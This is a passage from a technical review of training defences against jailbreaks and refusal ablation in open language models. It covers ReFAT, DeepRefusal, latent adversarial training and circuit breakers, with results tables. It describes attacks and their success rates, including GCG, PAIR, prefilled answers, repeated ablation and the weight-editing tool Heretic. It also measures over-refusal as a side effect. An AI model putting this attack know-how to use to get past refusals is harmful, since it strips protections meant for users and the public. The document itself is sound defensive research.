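XSTest compliance barely changed on Llama, from 97.2% to 97.6%, but fell from 92.4% to 88.4% on Mistral. Ordinary refusal training produced the same fall on Mistral, so the likely cause is the extra training on refusals, which both methods share, rather than the ablation. The fall is also only about four prompts out of 100, so it might not appear in a larger test.

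A more serious problem is that the training data included 150 XSTest examples. Together with the 100 test prompts, these equal the number of safe prompts in XSTest, so the models were trained on most of a small, distinctive collection and tested on the rest. The result shows that developers can train away this kind of over-refusal while applying ReFAT. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary requests such as those in WildChat, on which Yu and colleagues did not test.

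### An independent test

Muhamed and colleagues report less favourable results. For Llama-3-8B they used a publicly released ReFAT checkpoint, and for five other models they tried three to five training configurations per defence. Each cell below shows the undefended model, then the ReFAT version. The XSTest results cover all 250 safe prompts, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Model | Ablation success (%) | XSTest compliance (%) | MT-Bench |
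|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 85.1 → 4.4 | 94.8 → 60.4 | 7.89 → 7.37 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9 → 0.0 | 98.0 → 90.0 | 7.92 → 6.60 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 → 8.4 | 94.8 → 97.2 | 6.78 → 6.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 → 7.4 | 80.4 → 77.6 | 8.35 → 7.32 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 → 57.6 | 94.0 → 96.0 | 7.51 → 6.58 |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0 → 52.9 | 96.8 → 95.6 | 7.78 → 2.84 |

The Llama result for XSTest contradicts the one in the original paper. The two papers report similar results for the undefended model, so a stricter judge cannot explain the 37-point gap for the defended one. The released checkpoint also complied with none of the plain harmful requests, while the model that Yu and colleagues tested complied with 7.6%. The checkpoint seems to refuse more overall, perhaps because it came from a different training run. On the other five models, XSTest compliance changed by between −8 and +2.4 points, so ReFAT can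 cause heavy over-refusal but does not always do so.

That caution did not protect the Llama checkpoint against GCG, which succeeded on 30.6% of requests, compared with 27.7% for the undefended model. Yu and colleagues had reported that the defence halved GCG's success rate. The defence still worked against PAIR, reducing its success rate from 55.1% to 30.0%. The protection against ablation also did not hold for every model. On Mistral, ablation succeeded 57.6% of the time, far above the 21.1% reported in the original paper.

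The low rate under ablation on Llama also needs careful interpretation, because the checkpoint's MT-Bench score dropped to 2.46 out of 10 after one round of ablation. Some of the answers that the judges marked harmless were probably just bad text. A broken model is not much use to an attacker, but the defence was meant to keep the model refusing coherently.

Muhamed and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks with full access to the Llama model. With up to eight successive rounds of ablation, the attack success rate peaked at 60%. Heretic, an automated tool that edits the weights, reached 85.3% within 200 trials, almost the same as its 88.7% on the undefended model. ReFAT therefore gives downloadable weights little protection against someone willing to use such a tool. For a hosted model, only the prompt results matter, and neither paper tested a prompt attack designed to defeat ReFAT.

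### Ablating at random layers and tokens

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, developed a variant called DeepRefusal. ReFAT either ablates a harmful request throughout the chosen layers or leaves it untouched. DeepRefusal decides separately for each layer $l$ and each token $t$:

$$h_t'^{(l)} = h_t^{(l)} - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,(\hat r^{\top} h_t^{(l)})\,\hat r$$

$Q_l$ and $M_{l,t}$ are random switches, each equal to 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. Ablation happens only if both equal 1, so at the recommended $p = 0.5$ it affects about a quarter of all positions. The model has to recover its refusal from many different partial failures. DeepRefusal also trains the model to refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, which prepares it for prefilled answers. Yu and colleagues did not test ReFAT against prefilled answers.

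On Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal reduced the success rate of ablation from 92.5% to 0.2%, of prefilled answers from 86.8% to 0.4%, and of GCG from 24% to 2%. The success rate of CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, fell from 87.1% to 0.2%. But ablation still succeeded on 36.9% of requests on Llama-2-7B, and CodeAttack on 73.5% on Mistral-7B.

Xie and colleagues also tested a weakness similar to the one found in ReFAT, using 440 harmful requests in each of five languages: Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. Undefended Llama-3-8B complied with 20% to 29% of them, depending on the language, and the DeepRefusal version complied with less than 1%. However, the test used translated requests, whereas the ReFAT model failed against optimised suffixes that also switch the language.

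In their experiments on Llama-3-8B with different values of $p$, Xie and colleagues measured one drawback of the protection, over-refusal. They used 200 harmless prompts that look risky, half from XSTest and half from OR-Bench.

| Ablation probability $p$ | Ablation success (%) | GCG success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 34.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 22.0 | 23.5 |
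| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

Protection against ablation appears abruptly between 0.3 and 0.5, while over-refusal rises steadily and reaches almost half of the harmless prompts when ablation is constant. Values above 0.5 add almost no robustness. Even at 0.5, the model refused more than a quarter of the harmless prompts, although its training data included 500 examples meant to prevent this. Xie and colleagues say their method does not significantly increase over-refusal, but they give no figure for the undefended model, so their results cannot confirm this. The MT-Bench score also fell from 6.89 to 5.94.

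DeepRefusal computes the refusal direction once, from the original model. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it during training, as ReFAT does, ablation succeeded on 75.8% of requests. They found the recomputed directions unstable and often unable to control refusal reliably, which suggests that 64 requests may be too few for a stable estimate. Their result does not show that ReFAT fails, because they tested the recomputed directions in their own training recipe, which can switch sharply from failure to success, as the table above shows. Yu and colleagues and Muhamed and colleagues both found that ReFAT itself greatly reduced ablation success on Llama-3-8B.

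### Removing several directions

ReFAT removes one direction per layer at a time. A model that learns to refuse without it may simply come to depend on another one, which would explain why repeated ablation gets much further than a single round. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes a way to prevent this. The researchers find a direction that controls refusal, train the model to refuse without it, find the direction that the retrained model now uses, and then train with both removed. They continue in this way, always removing every direction found so far:

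$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h$$

The columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the first $k$ directions. Six prompt attacks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average, and the models complied with 88.5% of benign prompts. As with ReFAT, the training data contained XSTest prompts (200 in this case), so the compliance figure has the same weakness.

ReFAT may need to remove more than one direction when training newer models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing one direction suppressed refusal in the smaller Qwen3 models but not in those with 8 billion parameters or more, whichever of three methods the researchers used to find it. Removing three or five directions worked better. If removing one direction is not enough to disable refusal, then training with only that direction ablated prepares the model for too weak an attack. However, Muhamed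 and colleagues got a 90.7% success rate from ablation on undefended Qwen3-8B, using a separate direction for each layer. The results may differ because the two groups applied ablation differently, and it remains unclear how many directions ReFAT would need to remove on a current model.

### Varying how refusals begin

All these methods compensate for the dominant direction that refusal training produces. Varying how refusals begin in the training data may instead make that direction less dominant. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (August 2026) explains why. If every refusal begins with "I", training pushes the activations for every harmful request towards the same output token, and so in much the same direction. Varied openings should push them in more varied directions.

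The paper measures this spread with the stable rank of a matrix,

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2}$$

which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest of them. It equals 1 when all the rows point along one line and grows as they spread over more directions. For the matrix that records the first token of each refusal, the stable rank is simply 1 divided by the share of the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals begin alike, 2 if the most common opening accounts for half of them, and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common.

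The main experiment used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and 40 harmless chemistry questions that it normally answers. The researcher trained separate copies to refuse these questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens for the refusals. Training stopped once a copy refused at least 60% of the questions, so that all the copies had similar refusal rates before ablation. As the number of first tokens increased, the stable rank of the activations rose and ablation removed fewer refusals. In two copies that the researcher followed throughout training, ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 55 percentage points with 8 first tokens and 37.5 points with 16.

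Varying the wording of refusals takes almost no effort, and a developer could do it alongside ReFAT, though the study did not test the combination. But the evidence comes from one small model and a single-direction attack. The study did not test whether varied refusals help against jailbreak prompts or against an attacker who ablates several directions, and the paper says they are unlikely to be a complete defence. The study also did not measure over-refusal, which would have been hard to do in this experiment because the training consisted of teaching the model to refuse harmless questions.

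## Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) trains a model to refuse harmful requests even when its activations have been changed to make it comply. At each step, it searches for a limited change that makes the model answer a harmful request, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. The search doesn't assume which change will work, unlike ReFAT, which always removes the refusal direction. It can therefore find weaknesses that nobody has identified, but it takes more computing time than ablation and has more settings to tune.

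### An inner search and an outer update

Suppose we split the model at one layer. The first part, $f_\theta$, turns a request $x$ into activations, and the second part, $g_\theta$, turns those activations into an answer. LAT adds a vector $\delta$, the perturbation, at the split. If $y$ is a refusal and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss that rises as the model becomes less likely to produce it, the training objective is

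$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation holds the weights fixed and looks for the perturbation $\delta$ that makes a refusal least likely. The outer minimisation then holds $\delta$ fixed and adjusts the weights to make the refusal likely again. The inner search takes gradient steps and shrinks $\delta$ back whenever it grows longer than the bound $\epsilon$. Without a bound, the search could overwrite the activations completely, and the model would have no information left for recognising the request as harmful.

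This is the untargeted version of LAT, in which any failure to refuse counts as a successful attack. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper et al., 2025) used it against failures for which the developer has no examples. In tests on image classification, text classification and text generation, it usually made models more robust to new kinds of attack than perturbing their inputs did.

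Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, developed a targeted version. It gives the search a particular harmful answer $\tilde y$ to aim for:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big), \qquad \min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^{*}),\,y\big)$$

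An untargeted search can succeed by making the model write gibberish, which is not a refusal but is useless to an attacker. A targeted search has to move the model towards compliance. In the version by Sheshadri and colleagues, the search makes the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and the weight update does the reverse.

They perturbed layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together because perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and they set a separate bound for each layer. They changed only the activations at the prompt's tokens, since the search for perturbations and the weight update use different answers to the same prompt.

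The weight update also includes harmless conversations, without any perturbation, to stop the model from refusing everything. Llama-2-7B was simply fine-tuned on helpful answers to these, while Llama-3-8B was penalised for any difference between its output probabilities and those of the original model. The researchers found that the penalty generally worked better.

### Searching compared with removing one direction

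Within each training step, ReFAT removes the same directions from every harmful request it ablates. LAT searches for a separate perturbation for each request, which can move the activations in any direction within the bound. Whether LAT also prepares a model for ablation therefore depends on the bound.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, ablation moved a harmful request from (5, 5) to (1.4, 0.2), a distance of 6. With a bound of 6, the search could make the same move if it was the most damaging. With a bound of 3, it could move the request only halfway, although it could also find short moves in directions that ablation doesn't use. A model trained with the smaller bound might withstand many small changes and still fail when an attacker removes the whole refusal component. This may be one reason ablation still succeeded on 45.0% of requests when Yu and colleagues tested a Llama-3-8B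 model trained with LAT.

### Results against jailbreaks

Sheshadri and colleagues generated most of their training data with other models, using Mistral-7B for harmful requests, Zephyr-7B-Beta for answers to those requests, and Llama-2-7B-chat for refusals. They then compared ordinary refusal training with refusal training that also used LAT and perturbations of the input embeddings.

The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. The attacks include AutoPrompt, which optimises suffixes as GCG does, and a combination of GCG with many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of compliance. GPT-4o scored the answers using the StrongREJECT instructions, and the figures for the trained models are averages over three runs.

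| Measure | Undefended | Refusal training | With LAT and embedding perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, success (%) | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR, success (%) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Prefilled answer, success (%) | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt, success (%) | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG, success (%) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many-shot with GCG, success (%) | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| Compliance with harmless requests (%) | 100 | 100 | 99.8 |
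| MMLU (%) | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| MT-Bench, single turn (0 to 1) | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |

Refusal training alone blocked most of the optimised suffixes but made the model slightly easier to jailbreak with PAIR. The combined method reduced the success of every attack. Prefilling the answer remained the most successful attack, perhaps because the perturbations affected only the prompt and the model was never trained to refuse partway through a harmful answer, as it is in DeepRefusal.

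These results do not show how much of the improvement came from LAT, because the third column also includes embedding perturbations. On Llama-2-7B, Sheshadri and colleagues found that embedding perturbations without LAT cut PAIR's success rate from 17.7% to 3.0% and GCG's from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adding LAT gave the best average robustness, though little room for improvement remained.

The attack success rates in the table also depend heavily on the judge. On undefended Llama-3-8B, PAIR succeeded 8.9% of the time according to StrongREJECT and 54.0% according to the HarmBench classifier. Even the lower figures may be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues checked answers by hand and estimated that in some cases most of the attacks counted as successful had failed. Both judges ranked the defences similarly, so the ranking is more reliable than any individual percentage.

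On Llama-3-8B, untargeted LAT did much worse than targeted LAT against GCG and prefilled answers, and about as well or slightly worse against the other attacks. However, the untargeted version did less harm to general ability.

The combined method needed nine times as many forward and backward passes as refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. R2D2 therefore used about 700 times as many passes as the combined method, but only about 36 times as many GPU hours. The combined method took less than 12 hours on a single GPU, and on Llama-2-7B it matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure.

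#### Harmless requests and newer models

Compliance with harmless requests barely changed in these experiments, falling from 97.6% to 96.2% on Llama-2-7B and from 100% to 99.8% on Llama-3-8B. The test was fairly easy, though. GPT-4 wrote harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones, and the researchers counted refusals by searching for stock phrases. Yu and colleagues also found little over-refusal in the released Llama-3-8B model.

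Chen, Wang and colleagues got a very different result when they trained their own targeted LAT models in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026). Their Llama-3-8B refused 38.4% of harmless OR-Bench prompts, up from 10.0% before training. Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that the training data, the layers and the size of the bound strongly affect LAT, so a developer cannot assume a new run will have the same side effects as the released model.

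Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, applied the original LAT procedure and data to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma 2 models. They compared it with their own steering method on twelve jailbreaks. LAT reached higher peak safety on three of the models. On Llama-3.1-8B the two methods were about equally safe, but steering preserved much more of the model's general ability, measured by knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. A developer can also adjust the strength of steering after deployment, but must retrain a LAT model to change its balance between safety and general ability.

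LAT offers limited protection against someone who can fine-tune the weights. Sheshadri and colleagues tested this on models trained to forget hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge rather than to refuse requests. Retraining on two examples for up to 20 steps recovered 59.9% of the lost test performance in models trained with LAT, compared with 74.7% in models trained without it.

### How LAT changes the refusal direction

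*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) reports that LAT concentrates refusal in fewer directions in Llama-2-7B, although training under many different perturbations might be expected to spread it over more. The paper compares the original chat model with two retrained versions, one trained with perturbed input embeddings and one with untargeted LAT at the fourth layer.

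For each model, they took 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions and subtracted the harmless activation from the harmful one at layer 14. They applied singular value decomposition to the differences, which splits them into perpendicular components and gives each component's share of the total variation.

| Model | First component (%) | Second component (%) | Together (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
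| Original | 49.4 | 4.8 | 54.2 |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8 | 4.8 | 48.6 |
| LAT | 54 | 20 | 74 |

The paper concludes that a single vector captures refusal better after LAT. But most of the increase is in the second component, so these figures mainly suggest that the differences now occupy two dimensions. Some of the measured variation between harmful and harmless prompts may also have nothing to do with refusal, so only an intervention can show which directions the model uses.

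The researchers therefore ablated a refusal direction at every layer and token and counted how many of 520 harmful requests each model still refused. They also tried directions computed from the other models:

| Where the ablated direction came from | Original refuses (%) | Embedding version refuses (%) | LAT version refuses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 20.4 | 38.1 | 16.9 |
| The original model | 20.4 | 24.0 | 25.8 |
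| The LAT model | 10.8 | 13.7 | 16.9 |

LAT's clearest effect was to produce a refusal direction that is more effective for an attacker to ablate. The original model's refusal rate was 20.4% when its own direction was ablated, and roughly half that, 10.8%, when the LAT model's direction was ablated instead. With the same direction ablated from both models, the LAT model refused more often than the original, so the training seems to have made it somewhat more robust.

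The first row is the relevant comparison for attackers who have the weights, because they can compute the direction from the model they are attacking. There the LAT model refused 16.9% of requests (95% confidence interval 13.7% to 20.1%) and the original refused 20.4% (16.9% to 23.9%). The paper presents this as evidence that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to ablation, but the intervals overlap, so it is safer to conclude only that LAT did not help against this attack. The version with embedding perturbations did help, refusing 38.1%.

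It is uncertain how far this applies to the targeted version, which perturbs four layers and trains against compliant answers. The researchers ablated only one direction at a time, but the second component suggests a harsher test in which the attacker ablates two directions from the LAT model at once.

### Training without a harmful target answer

Targeted LAT needs a harmful answer for every training request. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes the training too narrow. If the target is always a direct answer, the search keeps finding ways to produce direct compliance, and the model learns to resist those. Real jailbreaks can also draw out harmful answers written as fiction, as computer code or in another language. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of ReFAT, because removing one refusal direction also tends to produce direct compliance.

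Their method searches for a set of perturbations that each change the model's behaviour in a different way. In the main experiments the set has 64 vectors. The software adds one vector at a time to the activations at layer 10 and measures how far the activations at layer 20 move as a result. It averages that movement over a batch of eight harmful requests, so a vector scores well only if it pushes different requests in a similar direction. If $c_k$ is the average movement caused by vector $v_k$, the search maximises

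$$\lVert C \rVert_{*}, \qquad C = [c_1, \dots, c_{64}], \qquad \lVert v_k \rVert_2 = 1$$

The nuclear norm $\lVert C \rVert_{*}$ is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It is higher when the movements are larger and closer to perpendicular. For example, if two vectors cause movements of length 3 and 4, the nuclear norm is $3 + 4 = 7$ when the movements are perpendicular and $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$ when they point the same way.

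The formula has no term for harm, so the method relies on the model normally refusing these requests, which means that a large change in its behaviour will often be a change from refusing to answering. In one run with 64 vectors, 17% of answers were harmful before the search and 67% by the end. The harmful answers also became more varied in meaning, and different vectors tended to produce role-play, code, other languages or direct compliance. The outer update then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all these perturbations, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

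#### Robustness and over-refusal

Chen and colleagues compared their method with targeted LAT, ReFAT and DAT, a 2026 method that generates more varied training prompts but still aims for fixed harmful answers. They used seven attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, translated requests and CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks. Their scores are average StrongREJECT ratings, on which 0 is best. Unlike attack success rates, these ratings account for how useful a harmful answer would be. The second column below averages the scores across the seven attacks.

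| Model and training | Average attack score | CodeChameleon score | OR-Bench refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| Targeted LAT | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| ReFAT | 8.9 | 18.9 | 16.7 |
| DAT | 8.7 | 19.4 | 15.4 |
| Target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| **Llama-3-8B** | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| Targeted LAT | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| ReFAT | 7.2 | 18.7 | 29.9 |
| DAT | 6.3 | 19.0 | 27.4 |
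| Target-free | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| **Mistral-7B** | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| ReFAT | 12.1 | 22.3 | 3.6 |
| DAT | 10.9 | 21.4 | 3.3 |
| Target-free | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

The CodeChameleon results fit the argument about coverage best. The other defences barely reduced the attack's score, while the target-free method cut it by roughly two thirds, as one would expect if the model had been trained to refuse when perturbations pushed it towards writing code. On Llama-3-8B, however, targeted LAT did slightly better against a few-shot attack, with a score of 6.8 compared with 7.5 for the target-free method.

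The target-free method also refused fewer harmless OR-Bench prompts than the other defences on Qwen and Llama, though not on Mistral. Its refusal rate was still about twice the original model's on Qwen and Llama, and more than three times as high on Mistral. It may refuse other kinds of borderline request more often than these figures suggest, because the training data included 1,000 other OR-Bench prompts. General ability fell only slightly, with average scores on three academic tests dropping by 0.8 points on Llama and Mistral and 2.6 on Qwen.

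Chen and colleagues also tried to show that variety, not just the number of perturbations, explains the improvement. On Qwen they found 512 vectors and compared training on all of them with training on the 64 most dissimilar. The two models were about equally robust, and both did better than a model trained with one targeted perturbation. This shows that 64 varied vectors are enough, but testing whether variety matters would also require a model trained on 64 similar ones. In a separate experiment, using more than 64 vectors added little benefit, so the smaller set might have matched the full one even if its vectors had not been chosen to be dissimilar.

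The method is fast if the developer has enough memory. It takes 0.012 seconds per perturbation, or about 0.77 seconds for all 64, while targeted LAT takes 0.85 seconds to find one. But processing all 64 together needs roughly 64 times as much memory for activations during the search. The best perturbation strength varied by model, from 1.5 on Llama and Mistral to 15 on Qwen. On Qwen, a strength above 15 increased over-refusal and slightly weakened the defence.

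The comparison did not include ablation or an attack designed against the target-free method, so it does not show whether training on varied perturbations would protect a model whose weights are public. Chen and colleagues also note that adding fixed vectors covers only a limited set of changes near the model's normal activations. An adaptive attacker could look for a prompt that changes the activations in a way that none of the 64 vectors imitates.

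## Circuit breakers and representation rerouting

ReFAT and LAT train a model to keep refusing under attack, while circuit breakers are meant to work after refusal has failed. They disrupt the model's internal processing once it starts to produce harmful text, so the answer often turns into gibberish. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) proposed the idea, along with a training method called representation rerouting.

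Representation rerouting does not rely on the refusal direction. A jailbreak that suppresses this direction makes the model less likely to decline, but the model still has to generate the harmful answer token by token, and rerouting disrupts that process. Zou and colleagues argue that the defence should therefore hold against attacks it was not trained on, because many different prompts lead to the same kinds of harmful answer. The attack also has to keep working throughout the answer, since the defence can stop it at any token.

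This argument depends on a harmful answer producing similar activations whatever prompt led to it. If a prompt produces activations typical of harmless text, the circuit breaker may never trip.

### The training procedure

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model as a reference. A second copy learns through LoRA adapters, which are small matrices added to the layers while the original weights stay fixed. The circuit-breaker set contains harmful text, and the retain set contains text that the model should go on processing as before. Training repeats these steps:

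1. Draw a batch from each set and run both batches through both models.
2. On the harmful text, penalise the trained model if its activations still point in a similar direction to the reference model's.
3. On the retain text, penalise any difference between the two models' activations.
4. Add the two penalties, using weights that change during training, and update the adapters to reduce the total.

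Let $h$ be an activation in the frozen model and $h'$ the activation at the same place in the model being trained. For harmful text $x_s$ and retain text $x_r$, the two penalties are

$$\mathcal{L}_s = \max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s),\,h'(x_s))\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_r = \lVert h(x_r) - h'(x_r) \rVert_2$$

The first is the rerouting loss, a rectified cosine, which means that negative values are replaced with zero. Suppose the frozen model's activation on some harmful text is (5, 5), as in the earlier two-dimensional example. The table shows the loss for four possible activations of the trained model on the same text.

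| New activation | Cosine with (5, 5) | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 1 | 1 |
| (7, 1) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (5, −5) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, 2) | −0.2 | 0 |

The rectifier limits the penalty to positive cosines, so training turns the new activation away from the original at a cosine of 0.8 but not at −0.2, which is already past perpendicular. Without the rectifier, training would keep pushing until the new activation pointed the opposite way. The aim is only to make the new activation useless for continuing the harmful text, and Zou and colleagues treat a perpendicular one as good enough.

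The total loss at step $t$ out of $T$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\Big(1 - \frac{t}{2T}\Big)\mathcal{L}_s + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_r$$

where $\alpha$ sets the overall strength, 10 for Llama-3-8B and 5 for Mistral-7B. On Llama, the rerouting loss therefore starts with a weight of 10 and the retain loss with a weight of 0. Halfway through, the weights are 7.5 and 2.5, and at the end both are 5. The low early weight on the retain loss probably does little harm. The two models are almost identical at first, so there is no damage to repair until rerouting has begun to change the activations.

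Training takes little compute. Zou and colleagues used 150 steps with a batch size of 16, applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and put adapters in every layer up to the 20th. Each run took 20 minutes on one A100. Muhamed and colleagues needed far more GPU time for ReFAT, though they used newer models and different settings. The trained model needs no extra computation at inference.

### Choosing the harmful and harmless text

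An uncensored language model wrote the harmful requests and answers for the circuit-breaker set. Zou and colleagues then removed examples that closely resembled HarmBench's standard behaviours, so that the models would not be trained on the material used to test them.

Llama-3-8B posed a problem because it already refuses most harmful requests. When it reads such a request, its activations may reflect the refusal it is about to give, and rerouting them would damage the refusal while leaving the harmful processing unchanged. The researchers therefore added training examples that contained only the harmful answers, without the requests. The model processes these examples much as it would process text after a successful jailbreak, which is when the circuit breaker needs to activate. This change cut the average success rate across six attacks from 5.8% to 2.5%.

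Llama's retain set also includes examples of refusals. These preserve the model's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests in plain language, so that the breakdown happens only if an attacker gets past the refusal. Leaving these examples out lowered the average attack success rate from 2.5% to 0.6%, but it also reduced the model's general ability. The Mistral model had no refusal training to protect, so its data needed neither adjustment.

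The rest of the retain set came from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary instructional conversations, and from XSTest. Because XSTest was used in training, it is a poor test of over-refusal in the finished model, as it is for ReFAT.

Zou and colleagues also tried pushing harmful activations towards a random vector, instead of just away from their original direction as the cosine loss does. On Llama, two versions of this failed to converge, and a third left an average attack success rate of 9.7%, compared with 2.5% for the cosine loss. On Mistral, one of the versions that had failed on Llama left a success rate of 2.8%, compared with 7.0% for the cosine loss, but it lowered the MT-Bench score from 7.5 to 7.1.

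### Results from 2024

The main test used HarmBench requests. HarmBench's classifier determined whether each attack succeeded, with manual checks of its decisions. The table gives attack success rates in per cent. TAP-Transfer reuses prompts that a language model developed to attack a different model. The last two attacks require full access to the model being attacked.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | With rerouting | Mistral-7B | With rerouting |
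|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4 | 1.2 | 57.8 | 4.9 |
| Human templates | 8.3 | 0.0 | 77.4 | 6.8 |
| AutoDAN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 93.4 | 0.0 |
| TAP-Transfer | 17.4 | 2.1 | 85.8 | 17.5 |
| PAIR | 18.7 | 7.5 | 69.5 | 23.3 |
| GCG | 44.5 | 2.5 | 88.7 | 11.2 |
| Translated requests | 19.3 | 3.5 | 34.1 | 7.3 |
| Prefilled answer | 84.9 | 3.3 | 95.0 | 4.9 |
| Manipulated input embeddings | 80.4 | 9.6 | 92.1 | 15.7 |
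| Manipulated refusal representations | 91.2 | 8.7 | 73.7 | 6.2 |
| **Average** | 38.1 | 3.8 | 76.7 | 9.8 |

The result for manipulated refusal representations is the best evidence that the defence does not depend on the refusal direction. This attack interferes with the signal that normally makes the model refuse, and it succeeded on 91.2% of requests against the original Llama but only 8.7% after rerouting. The result for prefilled answers, which put the model past the point where it would normally refuse, fits the same explanation. Rerouting cut that attack's success rate from 84.9% to 3.3%.

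Among prompt-based attacks, PAIR remained the most successful against both rerouted models, at 7.5% on Llama and 23.3% on Mistral. On a Mistral model, GCG succeeded 7.8% of the time against R2D2, which trains on GCG suffixes, and 11.2% of the time against rerouting. Across all the attacks, however, the average success rate against R2D2 was 31.7%, more than three times the rate against rerouting.

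A second Llama model, Cygnet, lowered the average to 0.8%, but it combined circuit breakers with other ways of controlling the activations, so its score does not show how much rerouting contributed.

The reported success rates for attacks with full access to the input embeddings were too low. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) raised them from 9.6% on Llama and 15.7% on Mistral to 100% on both. They add that their attack also succeeds every time against undefended models, and that such access is unrealistic for a model served behind an interface. Attackers can get it when a model's weights are downloadable. The 8.7% success rate for attacks that manipulate refusal representations may also be too low, because Zou and colleagues used one fixed configuration of that attack for each model, and a more persistent attacker might do better.

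#### Images and tool use

Zou and colleagues applied the same method to a model that reads images and to one that calls software functions. On 133 harmful requests with images, an attack that used full access to the model to alter the image succeeded 91.0% of the time before rerouting and 14.3% after. Instructing the model to avoid harmful answers worked well when there was no attack, but the attack succeeded against this defence 96.2% of the time.

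To test function calling, the researchers wrote 100 harmful requests, such as one to send a fraudulent email. When an attacker forced the reply to begin with a function call, Llama-3-8B complied with 82% of the requests before rerouting and 14% after. Its score on a standard test of function calling rose from 74.8 to 76.0.

### What trips the breaker

If rerouting responds to harmful content and not to the attack, its protection should depend on which kinds of harm the training data covers. To test this, Zou and colleagues divided the circuit-breaker data into six categories of harm, trained a separate model on each, and tested every model on all six. Each model was strongly protected against the category it was trained on. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, carried over to other harms better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. The choice of category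 mattered less for Mistral. A developer may therefore not need to anticipate every jailbreak, but still needs training data that covers the main kinds of harmful answer.

To find where in the network the breakdown occurs, the researchers also prefilled the opening of a dangerous answer and measured the cosine similarity between the original and rerouted models' activations at each token. In Llama, the activations at layer 5 remained almost the same, as expected, because the rerouting loss acts on layers 10 and 20. From layer 10 onwards, the similarity dropped sharply while the model was still processing the prefilled opening. The activations' norms often became much larger as well, although the loss does not directly reward this.

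The breaker sometimes trips later. With a slightly altered opening, Mistral's activations changed only after the model had begun to write. Zou and colleagues describe this as a common pattern under attack, in which the model starts a harmful answer but switches to meaningless text before it gives any useful information. These few worked examples show that the mechanism can behave as intended, but not how often it trips in time.

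### The cost in needless refusals

General ability hardly changed. Llama's MT-Bench score fell from 8.05 to 8.00, and its average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 68.8 to 68.3. Mistral's MT-Bench score fell from 7.60 to 7.53, and its average stayed at 65.4.

Over-refusal rose more noticeably. Zou and colleagues measured it on 500 non-toxic English requests from WildChat that users had sent to GPT-4. Rerouting raised Llama's refusal rate from 2.2% to 6.2% and Mistral's from 2.0% to 3.4%. For comparison, R2D2 refused 10.6% of the requests, and Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model, refused 20.6%.

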